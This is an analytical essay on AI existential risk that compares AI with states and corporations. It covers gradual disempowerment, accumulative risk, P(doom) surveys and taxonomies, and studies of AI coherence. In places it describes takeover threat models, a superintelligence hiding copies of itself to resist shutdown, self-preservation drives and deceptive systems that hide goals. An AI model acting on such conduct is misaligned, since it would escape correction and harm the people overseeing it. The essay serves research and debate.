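The record is good evidence against a risk of 3.6% a year. But it would be only about twice as likely with a risk of 0.1% a year as with a risk of 1%, and those risks imply very different futures. Someone who had good reason to expect 1% before looking at the record should still take that figure seriously.

There may be a further problem with disasters that leave nobody to study them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from how often disasters have happened will systematically underestimate those that destroy observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the idea with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in the past, and Q the chance that humans would survive it. By the usual rule for updating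 probabilities, the share of surviving worlds that have a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and a 10% chance of leaving survivors (Q), about 9% of surviving worlds would have one in their past. If nobody could survive such a catastrophe, Q would be zero, and survivors would never find one in their past, however likely it had been.

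The effect is much smaller for disasters that most people would survive. With P still at 50% but Q at 90%, a catastrophe appears in 47% of surviving histories, close to the true figure. Humanity would probably survive a nuclear war, so the 81 years without one are fairly ordinary evidence, though there isn't much of it. The problem is more serious for anyone who infers from our existence that states or corporations are unlikely to cause extinction.

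Philosophers dispute whether this bias exists. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it doesn't, even for events that would have wiped out all life, because a survivor can reason that she was more likely to exist if the risk was low than if it was high. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival alongside corporations is evidence against extreme pessimism about them, as the earlier comparison of a 1% with an 81% chance of survival assumed.

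*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that isn't biased by the fact that humans had to survive to make the estimate. But the limit covers only disasters that humans don't cause, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous states are.

### Gradual disempowerment

Organisations could also end people's control over their future without a war. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that steady improvements in AI could do this even if no AI system tried to seize power.

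States and markets serve people partly because they need them. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, and it has to worry about strikes. It also needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse. If AI did nearly all of this work, the government could raise its money from a few companies that run the AI, and a general strike would do it little harm. Companies would no longer need employees either.

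The changes in different parts of society could reinforce one another. People who earned less would have less money to influence politics, and governments that depended less on them might do less to protect their incomes. AI would produce more of what people read and watch, so ideas that harmed people could spread more easily. In the past, a culture that made its members unable to work tended to lose out, but that check disappears when machines do the work.

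Governments and corporations already pursue aims that many people don't share, but their need for human labour limits how far they can go. AI might remove that limit even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. One defender of this argument pointed out that organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. An AI that obeyed a ministry or a company would then serve people only as well as that organisation did, and he thinks organisations are less closely tied to human interests than they seem.

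*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a similar idea mathematically, though it treats the AI as a party with interests of its own. People are safe only as long as

D + C > s,

where D is how much the AI depends on people, C is what a conflict would cost it, and s is the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10% of everything the AI could produce. If losing their cooperation would cost the AI 8% and a conflict would cost another 5%, taking their share would lose it more than it gained. Once it no longer needs their cooperation, a conflict costs it only 5%, and taking the 10% becomes worthwhile.

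*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that an AI that wanted the land, food and energy people need could outbid them, without any hostility. This is a reply to the hope that AI would make the economy so large that people needed only a tiny fraction of it, and to the hope that an AI with no need for people would leave them alone. Laws might deter conflict, but somebody would have to enforce them against a very powerful AI, and people would have to trust the enforcer.

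This counts as doom only if the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. A country that hands its tax system to AI but can take it back after an election isn't permanently disempowered. But even if each decision to hand something over is reasonable, together they could weaken the institutions people would need to change course, and people might be left with formal authority they can no longer use.

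### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them heavily, or competition among easily copied workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them.

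The notes also raise the question of how the few dozen leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies could lose control. If their AI systems were truthful and loyal, the systems would warn them of what was coming and help them make agreements with one another. The notes therefore treat gradual disempowerment mainly as a way for power to become concentrated in a few hands, or as a result of misaligned AI. They include a rough guess that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

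One reply is that it matters whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship, and citizens and other parts of the state would resist. Defenders of the paper also doubt that wise advice is enough to prevent destructive competition. Several countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to stop it. They admit they don't know whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

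Even the notes describe a future that their author finds more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt and sell it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and don't dwell on long-term risks. They come to think it is fine for AI to spend some resources on its own projects, even ones of no value to people. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Nobody seizes power, but humanity's share of the economy keeps falling.

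The dispute over who loses power affects whether this future counts as doom. If a few hundred people controlled all AI, humanity as a whole would have lost its influence, but some humans would still be in charge. Someone who fears this outcome may be worried mostly about what powerful people and their organisations will do with AI.

### Small disruptions that add up

Gradual disempowerment can be peaceful, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a slow route that ends in collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligence taking over the world. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

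Suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than 100 units. Five separate AI problems each lower that limit by 15 units, leaving it at 25. A shock of 30 units now destroys the society, though neither the shock nor any one of the five problems would have done so on its own.

In her own example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and false videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust one another can't restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

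Someone can therefore expect doom without believing that any AI system is more dangerous than a large organisation. This argument does not require any single system to be capable of causing extinction, unlike the earlier calculation, in which each of a thousand systems had a small chance of killing everyone.

An obvious objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast disruption can spread, but interconnection also contributed to the recovery, because scientists and manufacturers in many countries worked together on vaccines.

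Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small problems will interact. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because it directs attention to early warning signs. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI. But she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with many unrelated problems. She accepts that researchers still need to test the idea, for example with simulations.

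### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, in describing the two slow routes, include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in their scenarios mostly watch as they lose their jobs and influence. Historically, people who lost out from new technology often organised against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

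Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. One region might lose control to AI while another restricts it, so the loss might be neither global nor permanent.

But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Britain industrialised anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to suppress a revolt. If they are right, people would have to act while the state still depended on them. Jedlička also doesn't conclude that the future will be safe. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict before such AI exists, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

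*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a calmer version of the same objection. It proposes a corporate form for AI agents and considers whether this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that slow problems leave time to understand and fix them, with help from AI.

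Even now, it is unclear how much voters can achieve. One participant in the debate noted that most of a country's citizens might want a company to turn off a particular data centre and be unable to force it to, certainly not quickly, because the law protects the company. He thought critics could fairly say that people lacked this kind of control long before AI. A defender of the paper could answer that officials and companies still need workers and taxpayers, so an angry majority can put pressure on them in ways other than voting. Elections would offer the protection that *How to Count AIs* expects only if AI left those other forms of pressure intact.

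### A country of geniuses

People who build AI also compare it to a state. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He then asks how a major state's national security adviser should assess it.

Amodei answers that the adviser should be very worried. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the essay for *Fortune*, quotes his view that such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thinks the world may face it within a year or two. He allows that progress might slow, but says that if it continues at its present rate, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

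The number and speed of these imagined people explain much of the alarm. Amodei says AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than humans. At only a hundred times human speed, 50 million geniuses would do as much thinking each year as 5 billion people, more than half of the world's population. Physical processes would still slow them down, but their advantage would be unlike any a security adviser has faced.

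Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect. People in a real country have broadly human motives, while AI systems could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien. If they were obedient, the danger would come mainly from whoever gave them orders. The AI country would also start in data centres that companies own and could at first switch off. A national security adviser has no such power over a foreign state, so in this respect the comparison may make AI look more dangerous than it is.

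Someone who accepts Amodei's comparison believes AI will be like an organisation, but much stronger than any that exists. A state usually faces others of similar strength, which limits what it can do. Rendall and colleagues think a government that got far enough ahead in AI could end this balance and dominate the rest. In their view, China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, but an American attempt to get there first could provoke a race, which would make war and careless work on safety more likely. They add that if people lost control of a superintelligence, it could itself become the dominant power.

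## How surveys and taxonomies classify views between doom and dismissal

Someone can fear AI a great deal without expecting it to kill everyone. Researchers and commentators have sorted people by their P(doom), by how they expect AI to behave, and by their reasons for expecting humanity to survive. None of these schemes sorts them by how dangerous they think human organisations are, so someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as a state can fall under almost any label.

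### A single scale of P(doom)

In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that online debates are usually between someone who thinks the risk from AI is zero and someone who thinks it isn't. People who worry about the risk also disagree widely with one another, and he listed some of their estimates.

| Person or group | Estimate in Alexander's list |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
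| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine-learning researcher | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working on AI alignment | about 30% |
| Alexander himself | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, on a related question | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

Later statements cover a wider range. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave less than 0.01% in 2024. The statistician Nate Silver gave 5–10% in January 2025, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 70–80% that April. In one week of September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and the software engineer who founded 15.ai gave less than 1% for extinction by 2100.

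People can give a low probability of AI doom for very different reasons. LeCun thinks AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is. The founder of 15.ai expects that people will always find ways to intervene, however advanced AI becomes, which is closer to how people live with powerful companies.

The scale also groups together people who disagree about how dangerous organisations are. Suppose two people each give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction. One gives states 5% as well, and the other gives them 0.01%. Only the first thinks AI is as dangerous as human organisations, but both have a P(doom) of 5%.

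### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but some respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4%. By the 10% threshold, the median respondent was not a doomer, although the mean was above it.

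Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field based on common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts. Five of the statements show where someone who accepts the parity claim might fit.

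| Statement | Share who agreed | Likely answer from someone who accepts parity |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Disagree, since organisations have goals |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Agree if she is thinking of small companies, disagree if she is thinking of states |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | Agree, since most organisations try to survive |
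| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | Depends on how dangerous she thinks organisations are |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Probably agree |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that it would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have a drive for self-preservation and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. An organisation fits neither cluster well, because it is an agent that people can partly control.

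The clusters also describe only tendencies. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, because the shares agreeing with each statement, 43% and 77%, add up to 120%. These people are neither doomers nor dismissive, but they might agree on little else.

Field suggests some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

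This doesn't show that learning about safety research makes people worry. People who already worry are more likely to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

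Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Views moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages caused the change. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

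Some respondents also described in their own words the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. Another thought people worried too much about rogue AI and too little about slow harms to society, such as fake news and inequality.

Respondents who give the first answer blame corporations and treat AI as their tool, so they aren't making the parity claim. The second answer is close to the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. She argues that her account can reconcile seemingly incompatible views of AI risk, since harms that look like a rival concern to extinction could be early steps towards a collapse. A respondent who expects slow harms might therefore have a high or a low P(doom), depending on whether they think society would recover.

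### Reasons for expecting to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) asks people who don't expect doom to explain how humanity will avoid it, and describes four ways. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two, extremely powerful AI arrives, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people can detect and disable any system that aims to (oversight).

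Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so P(doom) is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of working gets

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues call this person a moderate optimist. A pessimist who gives each only a 10% chance puts the chance of destruction at about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% puts it at 0.01%. The strong optimist therefore thinks destruction is 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly say that she thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely, but her 99.99% chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's 34%.

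They consider the strong optimist unreasonable because each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. For instance, a ban would need every country to agree, though each would gain by continuing to develop AI. They conclude that P(doom) is at least about 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful has a P(doom) above 5% unless she is at least 75% sure that humanity would survive if it did.

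How to classify the view that AI is as dangerous as human organisations depends on the kind of organisation. Someone who thinks AI will never become more dangerous than an ordinary company is predicting that AI development will plateau. Someone who thinks it will become as dangerous as a nuclear-armed state has to rely on alignment or oversight.

One of their critics, Rory Svarc, pointed to states, which have conflicting goals and seek power but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues replied that states deter one another partly because they have comparable power, which humans and a superintelligence would not have. They added that their estimates cover thousands of years, over which states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

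What parity implies depends heavily on the length of the period. If organisations had a constant 1% chance of causing extinction each century, the chance over 3,000 years would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Someone who thought AI equally dangerous would count as a doomer if asked about the next 3,000 years, but not if asked about this century. The risk may not be constant, though, since most of the danger might come while people are still learning to control AI.

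Another critic, Leonard Dung, described a future that the four ways of surviving don't clearly cover, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. This is the closest match to a world of rival states and companies, and Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add it as a fifth way. They give a simple model of why it might be safer than a single superintelligence. If any system has a 30% chance of being aligned, then with only one system, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. With many systems, about 30% will be aligned, and if the systems bargain instead of fighting, humanity survives with roughly 30% of the world's resources.

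They don't rely on this model. The systems might fight, it might be easy for the misaligned ones to kill everyone before the others could stop them, or the aligned ones might be less capable.

The classification also leaves out outcomes that someone who accepts the parity claim may fear most. Cappelen and colleagues use "doom" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The term doesn't cover AI taking political control while leaving people free in their private lives. They mention "P(gloom)" as an alternative for readers who care more about catastrophes that kill millions, but don't estimate it. Organisations have killed millions several times, so parity implies a high P(gloom) more clearly than a high P(doom).

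Kate Vredenburgh raised the further possibility that competition with AI might leave people alive but permanently badly off. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes this, but doubt that it is likely. They ask why an AI that wanted resources enough to reduce people to subsistence would stop there. States and companies have kept people poor for generations, but often because they needed the labour, and AI might not need it.

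### Reasons for not worrying

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a LessWrong post, sorts people by why they don't worry about superintelligence. "Fizzlers" think it won't arrive for a very long time, if ever. "How-sceptics" think it couldn't take over, and "why-sceptics" think it wouldn't want to. "Solvabilists" expect people to solve the problem in time, and "anthropociders" think an AI takeover would be good.

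Someone who accepts the parity claim is closest to the how-sceptics. Some of them think no AI could outsmart all of humanity combined. Others expect many AI systems to keep one another in check and to support existing laws and property rights out of self-interest.

The post presents each position as a complete reason not to worry, so someone with a P(doom) of 10% doesn't fully hold any of them. But it adds that weaker versions can combine. For example, she might think there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives, and then a 50% chance at each step that it could take over, that it would want to, and that nobody solves the problem in time. Her P(doom) would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, though she isn't confident in any one reason for hope.

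The fizzlers include people who expect civilisation to end before superintelligence arrives, for example in a nuclear war, so someone who is terrified of states can appear in a list of people who aren't worried about AI. This may be common. The post cites a British poll in which 61% of those who gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe said civilisation would be destroyed first, while 34% said AI couldn't defeat humanity and 35% said it wouldn't want to. A low P(doom) is therefore poor evidence that someone is optimistic about the future or about human organisations.

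*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) considers three arguments that critics of AI doom make in the media. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, for example by refusing to give it weapons or by turning it off. The argument from human frailty is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human weaknesses such as recklessness, bias and bad regulation.

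Human frailty is the closest of the three to the parity claim because it covers the weaknesses of organisations as well as individuals. Its proponents say AI is more likely to cause serious harm than extinction. They argue that governments and companies should deal with human and organisational weaknesses anyway, and that doing so would also prevent the worst disasters, so studying an AI takeover needs little funding.

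Swoboda and colleagues reject that conclusion. People may need to study takeovers to learn which weaknesses matter, and may be unable to overcome those weaknesses well enough. The argument also risks becoming trivial. If any disaster counts as human frailty because someone made a bad decision, then we learn nothing about how to prevent disasters by attributing them to frailty.

But they don't show that extinction is as likely as serious harm, so someone can accept their criticism and still think AI is as dangerous as organisations. They reply to the checkpoints argument that a superintelligence would hide copies of itself and prepare for attempts to turn it off. That is a good answer to someone who expects a superintelligence, but a weak one to someone who expects AI to be no more capable than a large company.

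They find little evidence for the distraction argument. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which would be surprising if fear of extinction had crowded out present concerns. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the evidence themselves.

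*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies disasters instead of people. It sorts events in which AI kills all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended them. Four categories cover events intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth covers events that nobody intended.

The taxonomy covers the fear of organisations, since two of its five categories are organisations that use AI to kill. But it counts a war in which a government used AI to kill everyone as an AI disaster, so it doesn't separate the danger of AI from the danger of states. It also leaves out disempowerment and doesn't estimate how likely each possibility is.

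### Labels people choose for themselves

Some people reject both doom and dismissal. *An AI Realist Manifesto*, a LessWrong post that was online by July 2023, calls its position "neither doomer nor foomer", where a "foomer" is someone eager to build more powerful AI. It says that AI is dangerous, especially if its abilities jump suddenly, but that a very fast jump is unlikely. It predicts that AI will cause social and mental health problems before disasters involving engineered diseases or microscopic machines.

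The manifesto's optimism depends on people learning from smaller disasters, which it calls warning shots. It guesses that decision-makers would need, at most, the collapse of an entire nation to take AI seriously, and it expects them to learn this lesson before doom. So an "AI realist" can expect a disaster as bad as anything most organisations have caused without expecting doom.

A commenter replied that smaller warnings had already come and people had learned little from them. He wasn't confident that a large one would come before AI could kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues identify a similar problem with bans that follow accidents. Small accidents are likely but rarely lead to bans, and accidents large enough to force a ban are less likely to come in time. They also note that cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

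Calling someone a "realist" gives little information about which policies they support or how likely they think doom is. The manifesto gives no P(doom). It supports voluntary slowdowns and opposes government involvement, but someone who agreed with all its predictions might still want strict regulation. Another commenter thought that most people who work on AI safety were already between the two camps, and that the media mainly reported the extremes. If the commenter is right, the label covers too many people to be very useful.

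*Domination*, an essay by the lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick, is harder to classify. Butterick thinks AI could cause a catastrophe without killing anyone, by badly damaging politics, the economy, popular culture, people's intellectual development or their emotional health. He considers such harms "much more likely than literal annihilation". People have nevertheless treated him as a doomer, and a friend called him a religious zealot.

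He proposes to define AGI as any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans, which makes power over people the criterion instead of intelligence. He expects it to emerge unplanned and to be "brutally stupid". It would use people to act for it, because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate, and would give them enough benefits to keep them from resisting. The result might resemble an advertising network that nobody controls, and so be very similar to the companies that run such networks today.

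Butterick gives no figure for P(doom), but his might be low if doom meant only extinction. He also fears that people could become like domesticated animals. That would be disempowerment, which counts as doom if it is permanent. His view that lesser harm is more likely than annihilation therefore doesn't show whether he is a doomer.

Butterick also argues that a catastrophe would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit from AI. This goes too far, because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and a single new medicine could save far more lives. For his argument to work, he would need to say how likely catastrophe is, or treat it as infinitely bad. He admits that AI's supporters make the opposite argument, that its benefits will be so enormous that holding it back is immoral.

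### One person under every scheme

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. As in the earlier example where parity was the best guess, she is 80% confident that AI will be about as dangerous as human organisations (a 0.5% risk of extinction) and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will be much more powerful (a 48% risk).

She expects AI systems to have their own goals but thinks people will probably be able to control them, partly by using some systems against others. She thinks serious damage to politics is more likely than extinction and wants governments to regulate AI.

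| Scheme | Her label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% threshold | Doomer | Her estimate just reaches it |
| Rob Bensinger's bands | AGI-wary | She is between 2% and 20% |
| "Doomer" as someone nearly certain of doom | Not a doomer | She gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding extinction from AI |
| Field's clusters | Partly each | She expects AI to have goals, but also expects people to control it |
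| Cappelen and colleagues' examples | Closest to the moderate optimist | Her 10% is nearer to 6.25% than to any of their other totals |
| *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* | How-sceptic, but only as a best guess | She doubts that AI could take over, but still worries that it might |
| Swoboda and colleagues' human frailty argument | Accepts part of it | She agrees that serious harm is likelier, but wouldn't neglect extinction |
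| Critch and Tsimerman's causes | None | They classify disasters, and she could fear all five kinds |
| *An AI Realist Manifesto* | Realist about the risks only | She wants the government involvement that it opposes |

Some of these conflicts are only about where to set the boundaries between categories. "Doomer", "AGI-wary" and "moderate optimist" all describe her 10% estimate. If she considered four ways of surviving equally reliable, she would have to give each about a 44% chance of working to reach 10%, which is close to the moderate optimist's 50%. But her estimate runs only to 2100, and it would be higher over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

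The conflict between "doomer" and "how-sceptic" matters more. She is a how-sceptic because she thinks AI will probably be no stronger than an organisation, but she is also a doomer because of what might happen if she is wrong. Nearly all of her P(doom) comes from that possibility, so evidence that her best guess is right would remove nearly all of it.

A man might give AI the same 10% chance of causing extinction, but also give states and companies 10%. The first three schemes would give him the same labels as the woman, although his estimate for organisations is twenty times hers. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask both how likely organisations are to cause extinction by 2100 without advanced AI.

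## Evidence on whether AI systems share the limits of organisations in ability and coherence

Someone who expects AI to be about as dangerous as human organisations assumes that AI will share some of their weaknesses. Organisations pursue conflicting aims, their members find it hard to coordinate, and they may do no better than their best member when a task needs a single mind. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems share these weaknesses, but they have mostly compared AI with individual people or single AI agents, not with real companies or states.

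### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The case for doom usually assumes that a superintelligence will be coherent, meaning that everything it does serves one set of aims. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, pursue inconsistent goals and often sabotage themselves. His "hot mess theory" is that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

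Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory on 14 scientists he knew. Four of them made a list of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one fixed goal could explain each entry's behaviour. He didn't tell them his theory, and nobody did both rankings.

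One group of raters judged the intelligence of living creatures, institutions and AI models, and another group judged their coherence. In all three categories, the entries rated more intelligent were rated less coherent. The raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and its results are only tentative. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual for intelligence because organisations are made of people. Raters may also mistake a plan they can't follow for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but harder to understand, and the same could be true of a large government compared with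 a small charity. The AI models in the experiment also dated from early 2023.

Even if the theory is right, it makes only one kind of disaster less likely. Sohl-Dickstein listed others that he found at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. In one, every side in a world war uses AI to direct weapons of mass destruction at civilians. In another, a single company wins the race to build AGI and its leaders' personal failings shape the whole future.

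### How AI systems fail on long tasks

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues measured the behaviour of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish consistent errors from inconsistent ones. Suppose a travel agent is supposed to book flights to Rome. If he always books Milan, his error is consistent, like that of a system with the wrong goal. If he books Milan one day, Oslo the next and Lima the day after, his errors are inconsistent. Statisticians call the consistent part bias and the inconsistent part variance, and

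error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a system always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included general knowledge and difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would respond to safety-related situations such as being disconnected. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and measured how much its answers varied.

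The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the longer attempts were about as accurate. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because harder questions take longer and make models less consistent.

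Making models larger had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or slightly more so, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models' ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to move towards it steadily.

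Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. This fits the parity claim, since organisations have caused many industrial accidents and humanity has survived them all.

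### Why an incoherent system could still be dangerous

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that error-incoherence describes the mix of a system's errors, not how many it makes. An extremely reliable system that made one random mistake in a million attempts would score close to 1, while a broken program that gave the same wrong answer to every question would score 0. The post also argues that most of the results on model size suggest that larger models make more consistent errors. In tests of another family of models, Gemma 3, this was true for four of five groups of questions.

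The researchers replied that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. They had studied only whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task.

All the tasks used to measure bias also had a known right answer, so they couldn't reveal a hidden goal. A deceptive system might answer every question correctly and still do something else when it got the chance. Hägele and colleagues also worry that developers might train a system towards a badly chosen goal. They expect other errors to shrink as models become more capable, which would leave the developers' mistake as the main source of error.

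A more basic objection is that a system's power matters more than its coherence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Sohl-Dickstein's post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, took him to be arguing that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently, and called this "obviously wrong". Jakub proposes in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* to ask instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings, since too much influence could kill people if they had no say in where it was directed.

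Sohl-Dickstein accepts that less coherent systems might be more effective. He suggests that effectiveness is roughly a system's total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. Suppose a company has 100 units of ability and uses 50% of them coherently, while an AI has 10,000 units and uses 5% coherently. The AI is a tenth as coherent as the company but ten times as effective (500 units against 50).

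A commenter on the critical post thought that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. He added that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, though a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the worm than next to the human. So even if AI is as incoherent as a large company, it could be more dangerous than one.

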